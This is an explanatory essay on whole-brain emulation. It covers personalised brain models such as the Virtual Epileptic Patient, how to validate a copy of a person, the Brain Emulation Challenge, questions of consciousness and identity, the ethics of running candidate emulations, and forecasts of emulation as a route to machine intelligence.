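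Some evidence suggests that the parameters contain information about the individual. Shahrzad and colleagues tested whether the parameters could predict people's scores on a reasoning test and two questionnaire scales, one for inward problems such as low mood and one for outward problems such as disruptive behaviour. With 20 parameters and 100 people, an ordinary regression would explain about a fifth of the variation in scores even if the parameters were random numbers, so the researchers shuffled the scores among people 10,000 times to see what chance alone would produce.

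Only the search that ended with vision and movement gave parameters that reliably predicted behaviour better than chance, most clearly for reasoning. Searching in the reverse order produced similar fitness scores, but its parameters predicted behaviour less well, so a modeller could not have told from the scores alone which parameters were more informative.

### The Virtual Epileptic Patient

Epilepsy surgery is a more practical test of personalised brain models. About 30 percent of people with epilepsy still have seizures despite medication. Surgeons can sometimes stop the seizures by removing the tissue that causes them, but no single test shows exactly where that tissue is.

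Huifang Wang, Viktor Jirsa and colleagues at Aix-Marseille University developed the Virtual Epileptic Patient to help find the brain regions that cause a patient's seizures. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the modellers use an ordinary MRI scan to divide the patient's brain into regions and a diffusion scan to map the connections between them. The equations for each region let it switch between normal activity and a seizure. Doctors record the patient's seizures with electrodes inside the brain, and the modellers fit the equations' parameters to those recordings. The fitted parameters give an estimate of how likely each region is to cause seizures.

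The developers first tested the method on 53 past patients. Doctors had also identified 60 percent of the regions the model flagged. But the doctors could have been wrong, so the outcomes of the 25 patients who had surgery are more informative. Among patients whose seizures stopped, an average of 2.8 percent of the flagged regions lay outside the tissue that surgeons removed, compared with 40.7 percent among those whose seizures continued.

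Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* says the second figure may reflect seizure-causing tissue the surgeons left behind. Another possible explanation is that patients with widespread epilepsy have more flagged regions and are harder to cure anyway. In one case the article describes, a woman's seizures returned a couple of weeks after surgery. Surgeons later removed another region the model had identified, and she had been seizure-free for five months when Jirsa spoke to the magazine.

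A randomised trial called EPINOV should provide much better evidence. Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software VEP* lists 356 participants in two groups, and surgeons can use the model's results for only one of them. Jirsa told the trade magazine MedicalExpo that all the patients had been treated, but that the researchers had to wait a year after surgery to see who remained free of seizures.

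*EPINOV Clinical Trial*, an account of a December 2025 meeting held by the European brain-research organisation EBRAINS, gives late 2026 as the expected end of this phase, with the analysis to follow. It also describes a patient for whom the model predicted that a smaller operation would have been enough, though nobody can now test that prediction. In September 2026 Zhao and colleagues still considered the method investigational, because nobody had shown that it improves surgical results.

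The same research group has also used these models to create 30 virtual patients, each based on a real patient's scans and recordings (Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*). Because the researchers set the parameters, they know the true source of each virtual patient's seizures and can test methods for locating it. According to EBRAINS's *Thirty New Personalised ‘Virtual Brain Twins’ Offer Ground Truth for Epilepsy Research*, the personalised models matched the patients' recordings better than a randomised group of models did. This suggests that the patient-specific settings mattered, at least for seizures.

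### How far these models are from memories and character

A seizure is unusually easy to model at the level of whole regions because it involves huge numbers of neurons firing together. A memory probably depends on much smaller differences. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so each of the 400 regions in the model by Shahrzad and colleagues represents about 40 million of them. The model uses one excitatory value and one inhibitory value for each region's activity.

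A person's 140 fitted parameters contain at most 1,400 bits of information, or about 175 bytes. The table of connections from the diffusion scan would add about 160 kilobytes, at two bytes for each of the 79,800 pairs. That is still hundreds of times less than the lowest of Landauer's estimates of what a person remembers. These numbers also represent only the strength of fibre bundles and the average behaviour of regions, so nobody could decode a childhood memory from them.

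The dynamic mean field model also has no senses, no body and no way to learn, so nobody could ask it a question. Its parameters may be weakly related to a person's reasoning ability or emotional problems, but so are many other measurements. We can learn something about a person from their score on a reasoning test, but the score doesn't reproduce any of their thoughts.

People working on these models generally have a different aim. In EBRAINS's *Medicine, AI, Simulation*, Lia Domide, who works on the European Virtual Brain Twin project, compares a digital twin to an ethical guinea pig on which doctors can try out treatments. She says scientists no longer see it as a frightening avatar that "steals your soul".

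### A model of the visual cortex trained on many mice

Researchers can match individual animals in much finer detail when they can record single neurons. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial neural network to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to videos. The network has four parts:

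- one works out what the mouse can see from the position of its eye;
- one tracks its running and the size of its pupil, because both affect how its neurons respond;
- a large "core" turns the video into a set of visual features;
- a "readout" predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted combination of those features.

They trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the other three parts. To see how much the shared core helped, they also trained a separate network from scratch on each new mouse. The score was the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to held-out stimuli, scaled so that a perfect model would score 1 despite random variation in the neurons' responses.

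| Test | With the shared core | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Recording time needed to score above 0.65 on new videos | Under 30 minutes | Over 60 minutes |
| Recording time needed to score 0.55 on drifting striped patches | 16 minutes | Over 60 minutes |
| Score for the MICrONS mouse, from 33 to 53 minutes per recording session | 0.58 to 0.76 | 0.48 to 0.65 |

Both networks had trained only on natural videos, so the striped patches were a new kind of image for them. Researchers later mapped a cubic millimetre of the MICrONS mouse's cortex. Saving time matters with such an animal because nobody can record from the tissue again once technicians slice it.

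The shared core acts as a strong prior. It contains what the eight mice had in common, so a new mouse's recordings only need to supply what is different about that mouse. A similar prior might reduce the data needed to copy a person.

The readout, which has to be learned separately for each mouse, is still large. It uses 514 numbers for each neuron, two for its position in the visual field and 512 for its weights. The researchers recorded between 8,000 and 10,000 neurons in each of the four new mice, so each readout contained four to five million numbers. The shared core reduced how long they had to record each neuron, but they still had to record every neuron whose activity they wanted to predict.

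Vision is also a favourable case because healthy mice process images in similar ways. Wang and colleagues point out that their model covers only parts of the visual system while mice passively watch a screen. A prior learned from other mice would help less with a memory that only one mouse has. Even for vision, a score of 0.65 leaves more than half of the predictable variation unexplained.

The readout also contains some information about the brain's structure. Wang and colleagues used a neuron's weights to predict which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to, and were right 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent by chance. This is impressive for a network that was not trained on anatomical data, but far from accurate enough to reconstruct a circuit.

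### Gwern's proposal to scan only what distinguishes a person

With a good enough prior, it might not be necessary to scan a person's whole brain. Gwern, in *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, proposes building a general model of human brains and then scanning only the regions that make someone different. An AUNN is a type of neural network that Gwern designed to learn from many kinds of incomplete data. The proposal has four stages:

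1. Train the network on as many brains and as many kinds of data as possible, such as connectome slices, recordings of single neurons and scans of whole brains. Label the data by region and by person, so that the network can model each region separately and still use what it has learned from other brains.
2. Also train the simulated regions to work together, by requiring their combined activity to match measurements of the whole brain or even a person's IQ.
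3. Give the network whatever general information is available about the person to be copied.
4. Scan the region that would add the most information, update the model, and repeat until the money runs out.

The plan relies on Gwern's view that people differ little. Gwern adds that large changes to most of the brain leave someone's identity intact, while damage to certain regions, such as the prefrontal cortex, can alter it drastically. If so, it might be enough to scan only the small part of the brain that matters most to identity.

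Brain damage provides only limited evidence about where the brain stores the information that distinguishes one person from another. If damage to the prefrontal cortex changes someone's character, that region is necessary for their character, but the distinguishing information and their memories could still be spread over the whole brain. The network could fill an unscanned region with something typical of humans, but the copy would then lack any particular memory the person had stored there.

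Gwern acknowledges that most data sets contain only one kind of measurement from each brain, and that there is hardly any detailed data on some regions from any brain. He also says it is unclear how to train the network on whole-brain measurements, or whether the network could reliably choose which region to scan next.

The scanning would still be a huge task. One percent of a human brain is about 14,000 cubic millimetres, and the largest human map at the level of synapses covers one cubic millimetre. But Gwern's approach would get better as the general model improved, and researchers could test it on mice first. They could scan part of a mouse's brain, predict the rest, and check the prediction against a full scan.

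### Can prediction replace mechanism?

A more radical proposal does not require a map of the brain's wiring. Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, argues that a model trained only to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour could eventually become indistinguishable from the animal, and might even be conscious, although nobody has worked out which mechanisms make the brain conscious. Mitelut calls such models "emulators", but by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition they would be simulations unless they also reproduced the brain's internal causal processes.

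The argument rests on a conjecture that behaviour and conscious states depend on the pattern of neural activity, not on its cause. As evidence, Mitelut cites operations on awake patients in which electrical stimulation produced emotions, images or a desire to act. Researchers can also make mice behave as if they had seen something by activating neurons with light. If an outside cause can produce these states, the brain's usual pathways may not be essential.

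Mitelut thinks enough data could be within reach. Recording 128 small areas of the brain in each of 15 rodents, 1,000 times a second for two years, would produce about 100 trillion measurements, similar to the estimated amount of data used to train GPT-4. More detailed recordings should give better predictions. Mitelut doesn't expect current types of fMRI data alone to be enough for a perfect copy, but sees no theoretical reason why a large enough amount couldn't work.

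Mitelut raises the objection that scientists should understand how the brain causes behaviour before they try to reproduce it. Mitelut answers that this requirement is too strict, and that whether prediction is enough is a question for experiments. This is reasonable, since engineers often build things that work before anyone can fully explain them.

Degeneracy is a harder problem for the theory. As the simulated zebrafish test showed, a program with the wrong connections can make almost perfect predictions in familiar conditions but much worse ones in a new condition. A predictive model would also miss any memory that left no trace in the recordings.

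The stimulation experiments don't remove this problem. An electrode can trigger an emotion because the patient's brain already contains the circuits that produce it, and Mitelut accepts that stimulation probably engages specific circuits. The experiments therefore show that the activity can start in more than one way, but not that a model without those circuits would respond as the patient does.

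Researchers could test the theory by training a model on an animal's ordinary activity and then giving the animal a drug or a new task. If the model predicted the response without further training, that would be good evidence that it had learned more than the animal's usual patterns.

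## How would a finished emulation be tested, and what would the tests leave undecided?

Researchers have no standard way to test a finished emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues count this among the field's main problems. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their findings, rates 12 well-known simulations as strong on wiring but weak on checks of behaviour. Various authors have proposed individual tests, though, and these fit together into a procedure:

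1. Before the scan, measure the person's abilities, memories and brain activity.
2. Build the emulation from some of those measurements and check it against the rest.
3. Repeat the person's tests on the emulation soon after it starts running.
4. Disturb the emulation and compare its responses with the person's.
5. Teach it something new, and keep testing it as it changes.

### Before the scan

The testers would give the person the battery of tests described earlier, then repeat it some weeks later to learn how much the person's own scores vary. They would also need to record things that an ordinary battery leaves out, such as how the person reacts to caffeine or a sleepless night and how the person learns, so that they can later check whether the emulation does the same. For instance, they could time how long the person takes to master an unfamiliar alphabet and test how much of it the person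 remembers after a month.

A question about someone's childhood is a good test of an emulation's memory only if the testers know the answer and the modellers don't. The person could write a few hundred such questions and leave the answers in a sealed file. Ideally the answers would appear nowhere in the person's messages or diaries, so that a model trained on those records could not pass by reproducing them.

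### Checking the model against held-out data

How the modellers divide the data affects how much the check can reveal. Suppose the person has done 1,000 tests in 20 kinds of situation. If the modellers hold back 200 tests at random, the fitting data will almost certainly still include examples of all 20 kinds. If they hold back four whole kinds of situation, the model has to predict behaviour in kinds of situation it was not fitted to. Zanichelli and colleagues put this ability at the top of their scale for judging a model's behaviour. The simulated zebrafish described earlier shows why, since a program with the wrong connections predicted familiar patterns almost perfectly but failed on a new one.

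*Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) recommends checking whether the model forecasts activity accurately, whether it has recovered the rules that govern how activity changes, and whether it responds correctly to disturbances that the modellers did not use to fit it.

On the forecasting check, a perfect copy's own randomness counts against it, as it did with the coffee drinker. If the noise in each measurement has variance *σ²*, the copy's average squared error is *2σ²*, half from the person's noise and half from its own. Testers can shrink the copy's half by running it *n* times from the same starting state and averaging the results, which gives

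*average squared error = σ² (1 + 1/n)*

With 20 runs, the error is only 5 percent above *σ²*, the part that comes from the person and cannot be removed.

### The first tests after start-up

Linssen and Koene suggest giving the emulation its first battery of tests immediately after the upload, under carefully defined conditions. This would catch copying errors before the experience of being an emulation had much time to change the results.

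However, some of the change would be immediate. An emulation might score higher than the person on an anxiety questionnaire because it has just learned that its body is gone. Its reaction times would depend on its simulated nerves and muscles as well as its simulated brain, so an extra 30 milliseconds might come from the body or the brain. The simulated body could also hide faults in the brain, as critics said of Eon Systems' virtual fly.

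Testers could reduce these differences by having the person take the original tests in the same virtual room, using a headset. They could also test the simulated body separately. The comparison would be cleaner if the emulation did not know what had happened to it, but then the testers would be deceiving someone who might have the moral standing of a person.

### Disturbing the emulation and teaching it

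The experiments on crabs showed that a disturbance can expose differences hidden under normal conditions. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* concludes that passive forecasts alone are not an adequate test of a model meant for experiments or control. The same reasoning applies to an emulation, because it will encounter many situations that the person never did.

Testers could in principle silence or stimulate any neuron in the emulation. But they could compare the results only with those of interventions that somebody had safely tried on the living person, such as common drugs, sleep deprivation or brain stimulation through the scalp. Most interventions possible in the emulation would therefore have no result from the person to compare with.

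Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years. Testers could check learning over seconds and days by teaching the emulation an unfamiliar alphabet, similar to the one the person learned before the scan, and comparing the two learning curves. Learning over years is harder to judge because nobody knows how the person would have changed in that time. Testers could at most check that the emulation changed at a rate normal for human adults. They would have reason to keep checking because Linssen and Koene warn that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it.

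### Why nobody can test the original and the copy together

Present methods of mapping synapses destroy the brain, so the person cannot take the tests alongside the emulation. If the emulation claims to remember a conversation that nobody recorded, there may be no one left who can confirm it. Testers also cannot get the person's answer to any question they think of after the scan.

A harmless scan would help only partly. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, points out that a replica of a specific person would diverge from the original over time. Their experiences would differ from the first minute, and chaos in the brain would make them diverge even if their experiences were the same. Testers would therefore still have to compare ranges of behaviour instead of single answers.

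Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing the copying method on many animals before using it on a person. For example, they could train each of 20 mice to turn left or right in a maze, with the direction chosen at random for each mouse, and then scan the brains. A separate team that did not know which direction each mouse had learned would build the emulations and put each one in a virtual maze. All 20 would turn the correct way by chance only about once in a million attempts. Success would show that the method preserves something an individual has learned, although a left or right turn is only one bit of information and a human memory contains much more.

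No one has yet shown even a simpler version of this. The Carboncopies Foundation and a partner organisation are offering $100,000 for the first demonstration that someone can read a non-trivial memory from a map of synapses alone, according to the foundation's newsletter (Carboncopies, 2025). Scientists at their 2025 meeting were still debating what should count as non-trivial.

### The Brain Emulation Challenge

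Researchers can also test a method on artificial tissue whose workings are fully known. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* proposes this because no one has a complete and correct account of both the structure and function of any real brain, even a fly's. The project is modelled on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that let computer-vision researchers compare their programs on equal terms.

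The foundation's software grows virtual neurons with realistic branches, connects them and tunes the synapses so that the circuit performs a particular function. It then produces the data that laboratory instruments would have collected, with noise, including electron microscope images and recordings of activity. Participants receive the data but are not told the function. They submit a working model, and the organisers compare it with the original circuit.

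One of the practice circuits in Carboncopies' *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* has five main neurons and two inhibitory ones. Its output neuron should fire if a spike arrives at one input but not if spikes arrive at both. Inhibition stops the output when both inputs are active. The last column of the table shows what happens if a reconstruction misses this inhibition.

| First input | Second input | Correct output | Output without the inhibition |
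|---|---|---|---|
| No spike | No spike | No spike | No spike |
| Spike | No spike | Spike | Spike |
| No spike | Spike | Spike | Spike |
| Spike | Spike | No spike | Spike |

A faulty reconstruction of a circuit with two on/off inputs could have almost all the right connections and give the right output for three of the four input combinations. If it failed only when both inputs were active, a tester who activated one input at a time would never find the fault. Four trials are enough to test every combination in this circuit, but a circuit with 30 such inputs would have more than a billion combinations.

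The Challenge scores structure and function separately. The structural score compares the two wiring diagrams and lists the changes that would turn the submitted one into the original. The functional score, which counts most, depends on whether the model responds to test inputs as the original circuit did. Carboncopies also describes a score for how similar the two circuits' activity is. The faulty circuit would lose few structural points for its missing inhibition, but it would fail on function. A circuit with quite different wiring that stopped the output in some other way would pass on function but score poorly on structure.

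The Carboncopies Foundation puts function first, which is consistent with its insistence, when criticising Eon's fly, that outward behaviour is not enough. The function of a small circuit is part of a brain's inner workings, so an emulation whose circuits all behaved correctly would match the original internally at that scale.

A second practice circuit is closer to the problem of copying an individual. The strengths of its synapses store seven patterns of activity, each representing a place in a maze. To pass, a reconstruction has to recover those seven patterns, which a generic circuit of the same type would not contain even though its neurons and wiring would be similar.

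The weakness of artificial tissue is that its designers have to decide how it works, including what neural code it uses, which is the way spikes represent information. Some of the information might lie in how often neurons fire, for example, or in the exact timing of their spikes. Carboncopies considers it almost certain that some of its assumptions are wrong or incomplete, and suggests treating the artificial tissue as if it came from a newly discovered species related to known ones.

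This is a reasonable way to find bad methods, because a method that cannot recover a seven-neuron circuit from clean artificial data is unlikely to recover a person from a real brain. But a method could succeed because it relies on the designers' assumptions, and then fail on real tissue. Carboncopies agrees that success on artificial data doesn't guarantee success on biological data. nuSPIC was an earlier challenge built on simple spiking networks. Its organisers had a more basic doubt, because they saw no clear evidence that anyone could work out what a network does even from complete knowledge of its structure and activity.

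In December 2025 the foundation was still preparing to launch the main Challenge.

### Linking a living brain to emulated parts

Testers could compare original and copy directly if they emulated one region at a time while the rest of the brain was still alive. Serruya (2017), in *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation*, describes the equipment this would need. Electrodes record spikes in the living brain, and a computer calculates how an emulated region would respond to them. The computer then delivers the result by stimulating neurons elsewhere in the brain.

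Researchers could test the emulated region by first running it alongside the living one, giving both the same inputs and comparing their outputs. If the outputs matched, they could temporarily silence the living region and let the emulated one take over. The person could report anything that seemed wrong, and the researchers could switch back. Serruya himself wants instead to treat brain damage and to use the patient's responses to improve the emulation.

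Serruya estimates that a useful link would need at least 840 neurons. The cortex has about 180 distinct areas. Surgeons could probably reach two-thirds of them, and seven neurons per area may be enough to decode something useful. He expects the best results to need thousands or tens of thousands. That many neurons could be enough for a medical device but would reveal very little about whether an emulation had the right synapses.

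Another difficulty is that scanning cannot map a region's synapses while the region is still working. Researchers would therefore have to build the emulated region from recordings of its activity, and many different circuits could fit the same recordings.

Memory prostheses are the nearest thing to such a link in people. They use a model that predicts spikes in one part of the hippocampus, a structure needed for forming memories, from spikes in another. Serruya describes experiments in which stimulating the hippocampus with patterns associated with correct answers improved performance on memory tasks. In a 2018 study by Robert Hampson and colleagues, stimulation based on each patient's own activity raised epilepsy patients' scores on a memory test by about 35 percent.

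These results show that a model of a few neurons can capture something useful about how one person forms memories. But the prosthesis assists a living hippocampus rather than replacing it. A copy of the hippocampus should also reproduce the person's forgetting, so improved memory, though a medical success, is not evidence that the model copies the hippocampus accurately.

Serruya describes a much simpler case in which researchers replaced living tissue. Nerve tissue from a lamprey, an eel-like fish, controlled a small robot. The researchers worked out equations for how the tissue turned inputs into outputs, and hardware running those equations could then take the tissue's place. Serruya warns that such equations may hold only under the conditions in which researchers measured the tissue. In *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics*, Koene (2006) asks whether matching inputs and outputs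 is enough, given that temperature, oxygen and other chemicals also affect how neurons work.

Replacing a whole brain in small steps could also let undetected losses accumulate. If each of 100 steps preserved 99 percent of what mattered, and the losses compounded, only 37 percent would remain (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A loss of 1 percent is too small for most psychological tests to detect, and the person might not notice it either. Testers should therefore compare each stage with measurements from before the first replacement as well as with the previous stage. The living parts of the brain could also learn to compensate for a faulty replacement, which might hide the fault until no living tissue remained.

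### Would a perfect copy be conscious?

If an emulation passed every test, the main argument that it was conscious would come from functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their role in causing behaviour and other mental states. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes distress, avoidance and so on, regardless of the material it occurs in.

*WHAT IS A MIND?* defends a version of this with a thought experiment about gradual replacement:

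1. Replace one chunk of a brain with a device that has the same effects on everything around it.
2. The person goes on speaking, acting and thinking exactly as before.
3. It would be absurd to suppose that their experience had changed, since nothing they say, do or believe reflects a change.
4. The material of the chunk therefore made no difference to their experience, only its causal role did.
5. The same reasoning applies to every other chunk, until none of the original brain is left.

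The philosopher David Chalmers has a version of this argument. If experience faded as the replacement went on, at some stage the person would have only the faintest experience of red while sincerely insisting that it was as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person with a normally functioning mind could be so wrong about their own experience.

Opponents reject the third step because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who have gone blind, for example, insist that they can see. A functionalist can reply that those patients have brain damage that affects how they think, whereas the replaced brain works normally. But this reply works only if normal functioning guarantees accurate beliefs about experience, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

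In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block argues that functionalism attributes minds to things that do not have them. In his most famous example, the people of China each do the job of one neuron, communicating by radio to control an artificial body. The system could have the same organisation as a brain, at least for a while, yet Block doubts that it would feel anything. Functionalists can answer that a brain would seem just as unlikely to be conscious to anyone who saw only its individual cells. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware, so a perfect emulation on an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness.

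The Carboncopies Foundation sides with the functionalists. Writing for the foundation, Randal Koene argues that people only have access to the brain's reports of experience, and that a first-person point of view arises in any system with a model of the world and a model of itself within it. An accurate emulation would have both models, and so would have such a point of view. This explains why an emulation would say it was conscious, but Block could accept that explanation and still ask whether the statement was true. The foundation itself says the theory does not explain the character of particular sensations.

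More testing could not settle the dispute, because both sides expect a perfect emulation to give the same answers. Linssen and Koene mention proposed tests of consciousness, such as checking whether a subject understands scenes from a film, but these measure abilities the emulation would have whether or not it was conscious. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that no theory is developed enough to justify trusting a measurement of consciousness. She added that even a theory that worked for human brains might not work for machines.

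### Would it be the same person?

A conscious copy might still be a different person from the original. Qiyao Liang, also at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that uploading would be catastrophic if it merely copied someone's consciousness while the original person died. Whether uploading would merely make a copy depends on what a person's survival requires.

The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine on Earth destroys a person's body while recording the state of every cell, and another machine builds an exact replica on Mars. Many people would regard this as a fast way to travel. In a second version, the machine leaves the original alive but damages his heart, and he will die within days. He can talk to his replica, and it now seems obvious that the replica is someone else.

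Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, not identity. By this he meant the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that connect someone to their future self. The replica has this continuity with the original in both versions. Parfit therefore thought that being destroyed and replicated was about as good as ordinary survival, even if the replica was not strictly the same person.

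In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers gives one argument that a person would not survive uploading and one that they would. The pessimistic argument starts with a scan that leaves the original unharmed. The original is clearly still the person, so the upload is not. Destroying the original during the scan would not turn the upload into that person, so destructive uploading is a form of death. The optimistic argument starts with someone who has 1 percent of their brain replaced each month for 100 months. They presumably survive each month, so they survive the whole process. If speed makes no difference, they would also survive if it took only a few seconds, which looks much like destructive uploading.

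Chalmers was not sure which argument was right, and considered gradual uploading the safest choice. Someone who accepts Parfit's view has less reason to prefer gradual uploading if the quick method gives an equally accurate copy. Some people would reject both methods. Lienkaemper says that she is her body as much as her thoughts, and that a life only as thoughts on a computer would not be meaningful.

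A fitness function can measure some of what Parfit cared about, since it can compare memories and character. But it cannot measure identity if identity depends on there being only one copy, because the score *F(c, p)* depends only on the candidate and the person. If an operator starts a second copy of a perfect emulation, the first one's score stays the same, even though the copies are now two people and cannot both be the original person.

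### The ethics of running the candidates

A search for the best emulation may create many minds and discard nearly all of them, because each candidate has to be run before its behaviour can be scored. The brain-scan models described earlier were far too simple to raise any moral question, but their search gives an idea of the scale. It covered up to 12,000 candidates per person and simulated five minutes of activity for each, or up to 1,000 hours in total. If the candidates were emulations of a human brain, that would be about six weeks of experience, most of it in minds with something wrong with them. A million candidates, at five minutes each, would together have almost ten years.

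A faulty candidate might be confused, in pain or having a seizure. Linssen and Koene warn that low-fidelity emulations could suffer from mental disorders that do not exist in nature. A search would routinely produce such emulations, because it has to try bad settings to rule them out.

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat virtual animals. The rule, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. Cruelty to an emulated mouse would then be as wrong as cruelty to a real one. If the rule also covers emulated humans, an emulation that poorly matched the person it was meant to copy would deserve the treatment owed to a person with brain damage.

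The researchers could not then simply delete the emulation. Sandberg argues that ending an emulation is wrong if it would be wrong to end the life of a human in the same condition. He foresees many emulation "patients" who need expensive computing, have no realistic prospect of a cure and do nothing to improve the technology. Storing them without running them would be cheaper, but Gizmodo's article on Sandberg's work asks whether anyone would store an emulation indefinitely.

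Death may be less bad for an emulation with a backup. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that emulations could have "partial deaths", in which they lose only their memories since the last backup. Deleting a candidate after five minutes would be similar if an almost identical one kept running. It would be worse if the candidate had a distinctive personality or set of memories, because no other candidate could continue its life. A backup also cannot undo past suffering.

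In the discussion thread *Ethics of brain emulation*, one reader of a draft of Sandberg's paper objected that it discusses suffering in software without defining suffering. Another replied that pain has no fully objective definition in humans either, and that everyone who has suffered knows what it is. A third suggested judging minds by what they do in response to their circumstances. When this was criticised for ignoring people who are paralysed, the reply was that one could examine the brain to see what it would do if it could move. In a search, a candidate with faulty connections to its virtual body could be in agony without any outward sign, so testers would need some way to recognise suffering in the activity of its neurons.

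Anyone who is sure that computers cannot be conscious will think that running candidate emulations harms no one. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that two beings deserve different moral treatment only if they differ in a relevant way, and that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any such way. A lack of consciousness would be a relevant difference, so the argument does not settle how emulations should be treated. But uncertainty about whether they are conscious is enough to make large searches worrying. If there is a 1 percent chance that the candidates are conscious, the expected number of conscious minds in a search that runs a million of them is 10,000.

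The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. *The problem of artificial suffering* points out that his argument has major implications for brain emulation. A ban would protect the candidates, but it would also delay medical benefits and leave people who died in the meantime with no chance of emulation.

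Sandberg prefers precautions. In Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a press release about his paper, he says modellers urgently need to guard against suffering in software. He has suggested giving emulations virtual painkillers. Modellers could also reject candidates with bad wiring before running them, fit small circuits separately, and practise on artificial tissue so that they need fewer attempts with a human brain. They could keep candidates in a state like deep anaesthesia for some tests of activity, but they would have to wake a candidate to test its personal memories.

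## Could emulation reach machine intelligence before other methods do?

An emulation that worked like a healthy human brain would be an intelligent machine, whoever's brain it resembled. Some researchers have therefore seen whole-brain emulation as a route to machine intelligence, meaning software that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The argument has five steps:

1. The human brain is a physical system that produces general intelligence, so general intelligence is possible.
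2. An accurate enough copy of the brain's workings would be intelligent too.
3. To make the copy, researchers need an inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects the others. They don't need to know why the whole thing thinks.
4. People who try to write an intelligent program from scratch do need to know that, or something like it, and nobody can tell how far off the answer is.
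5. Better microscopes and computers might therefore produce a thinking machine before better theories do.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that researchers could learn everything about the brain's components and still have no idea how those components produce intelligence. Emulation seemed to have a well-defined goal that people might reach by extending existing technology, while AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. Sandberg and Bostrom still expected emulation to require a broad understanding of the brain's low-level processes, and enough understanding of its higher-level ones to test the models. Byrnes's examples of odd synapses and slow chemical timers suggest there could be a lot to learn.

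The fourth step is less convincing now, because emulation is no longer the only serious way to build an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) contrasts emulation with the work of AI researchers who "directly and explicitly design and write software" to do what brains do. But engineers who train a large neural network don't write out its abilities, and they don't have a theory of intelligence. They choose the network's structure and a rule for adjusting its parameters, supply a great deal of data and test the result.

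### Any healthy human brain would do

Emulation could produce machine intelligence without matching a simulated brain to one person, because a generic brain at level 4 on the Roadmap's scale would be enough if it could also do a job. Degeneracy would matter less, because two candidates with different wiring would both succeed if both could think and learn.

A generic emulation would probably start from one person's connectome and use other people's data to fill the gaps, because modellers could not simply average people's brains. As the two-neuron chain showed, the average of two good settings can be a bad one. The emulation would also have to preserve much of what that person had learned, since a brain with normal anatomy but scrambled synaptic strengths would not know any language. The alternative is to emulate something like an infant's brain and teach it. That would require accurate rules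 for how synapses change, and at normal speed the teaching would take years.

### What the Roadmap expected

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a fixed sum of money would buy a computer powerful enough to run an emulation. They based one set of estimates on the falling price of supercomputers and a more cautious set on ordinary computers. The table shows the years their figures imply for a budget of $1 billion.

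| Level of detail | Processing needed (FLOPS) | Year, from supercomputer prices | Year, from ordinary computer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2022 | 2049 |

The cautious estimate for a spiking network was nearly right. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are detailed enough. But these dates cover only the hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning facilities, but the shortage of recordings and of ways to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure now looks at least as serious.

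They listed AI as a technology that might overtake emulation, and said its success would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulating brains. They did not predict which would come first.

They also considered how suddenly emulation might arrive. If computing power were the last obstacle, people would see emulations of larger and larger animals and have time to prepare. If image interpretation or neuron models came last, computers would already be fast enough, and researchers might move quickly from simple brains to human ones. The second case looks closer to the present situation, though the cost of scanning would still slow the move to larger brains.

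### What Bostrom and Hanson expected

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats emulation as one of several routes to machines much more capable than people. According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), a guide to part of the book, Bostrom thought the necessary technologies were attainable by very roughly mid-century. He wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014) that nobody knew which route would get there first. He cited a survey of AI researchers that gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, by any route.

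Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. Forty-six percent of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose emulation, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers did.

Hanson was much more confident that emulation would come first. *The Age of Em* describes a world in which emulated people, or "ems", arrive before anyone has built human-level AI by other means. Hanson expected this within about a century. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he explained why he thought ordinary AI would take longer. He had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how much of the distance to human ability their field had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that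 rate, he estimated, ordinary AI would take 200 to 400 years to reach human level.

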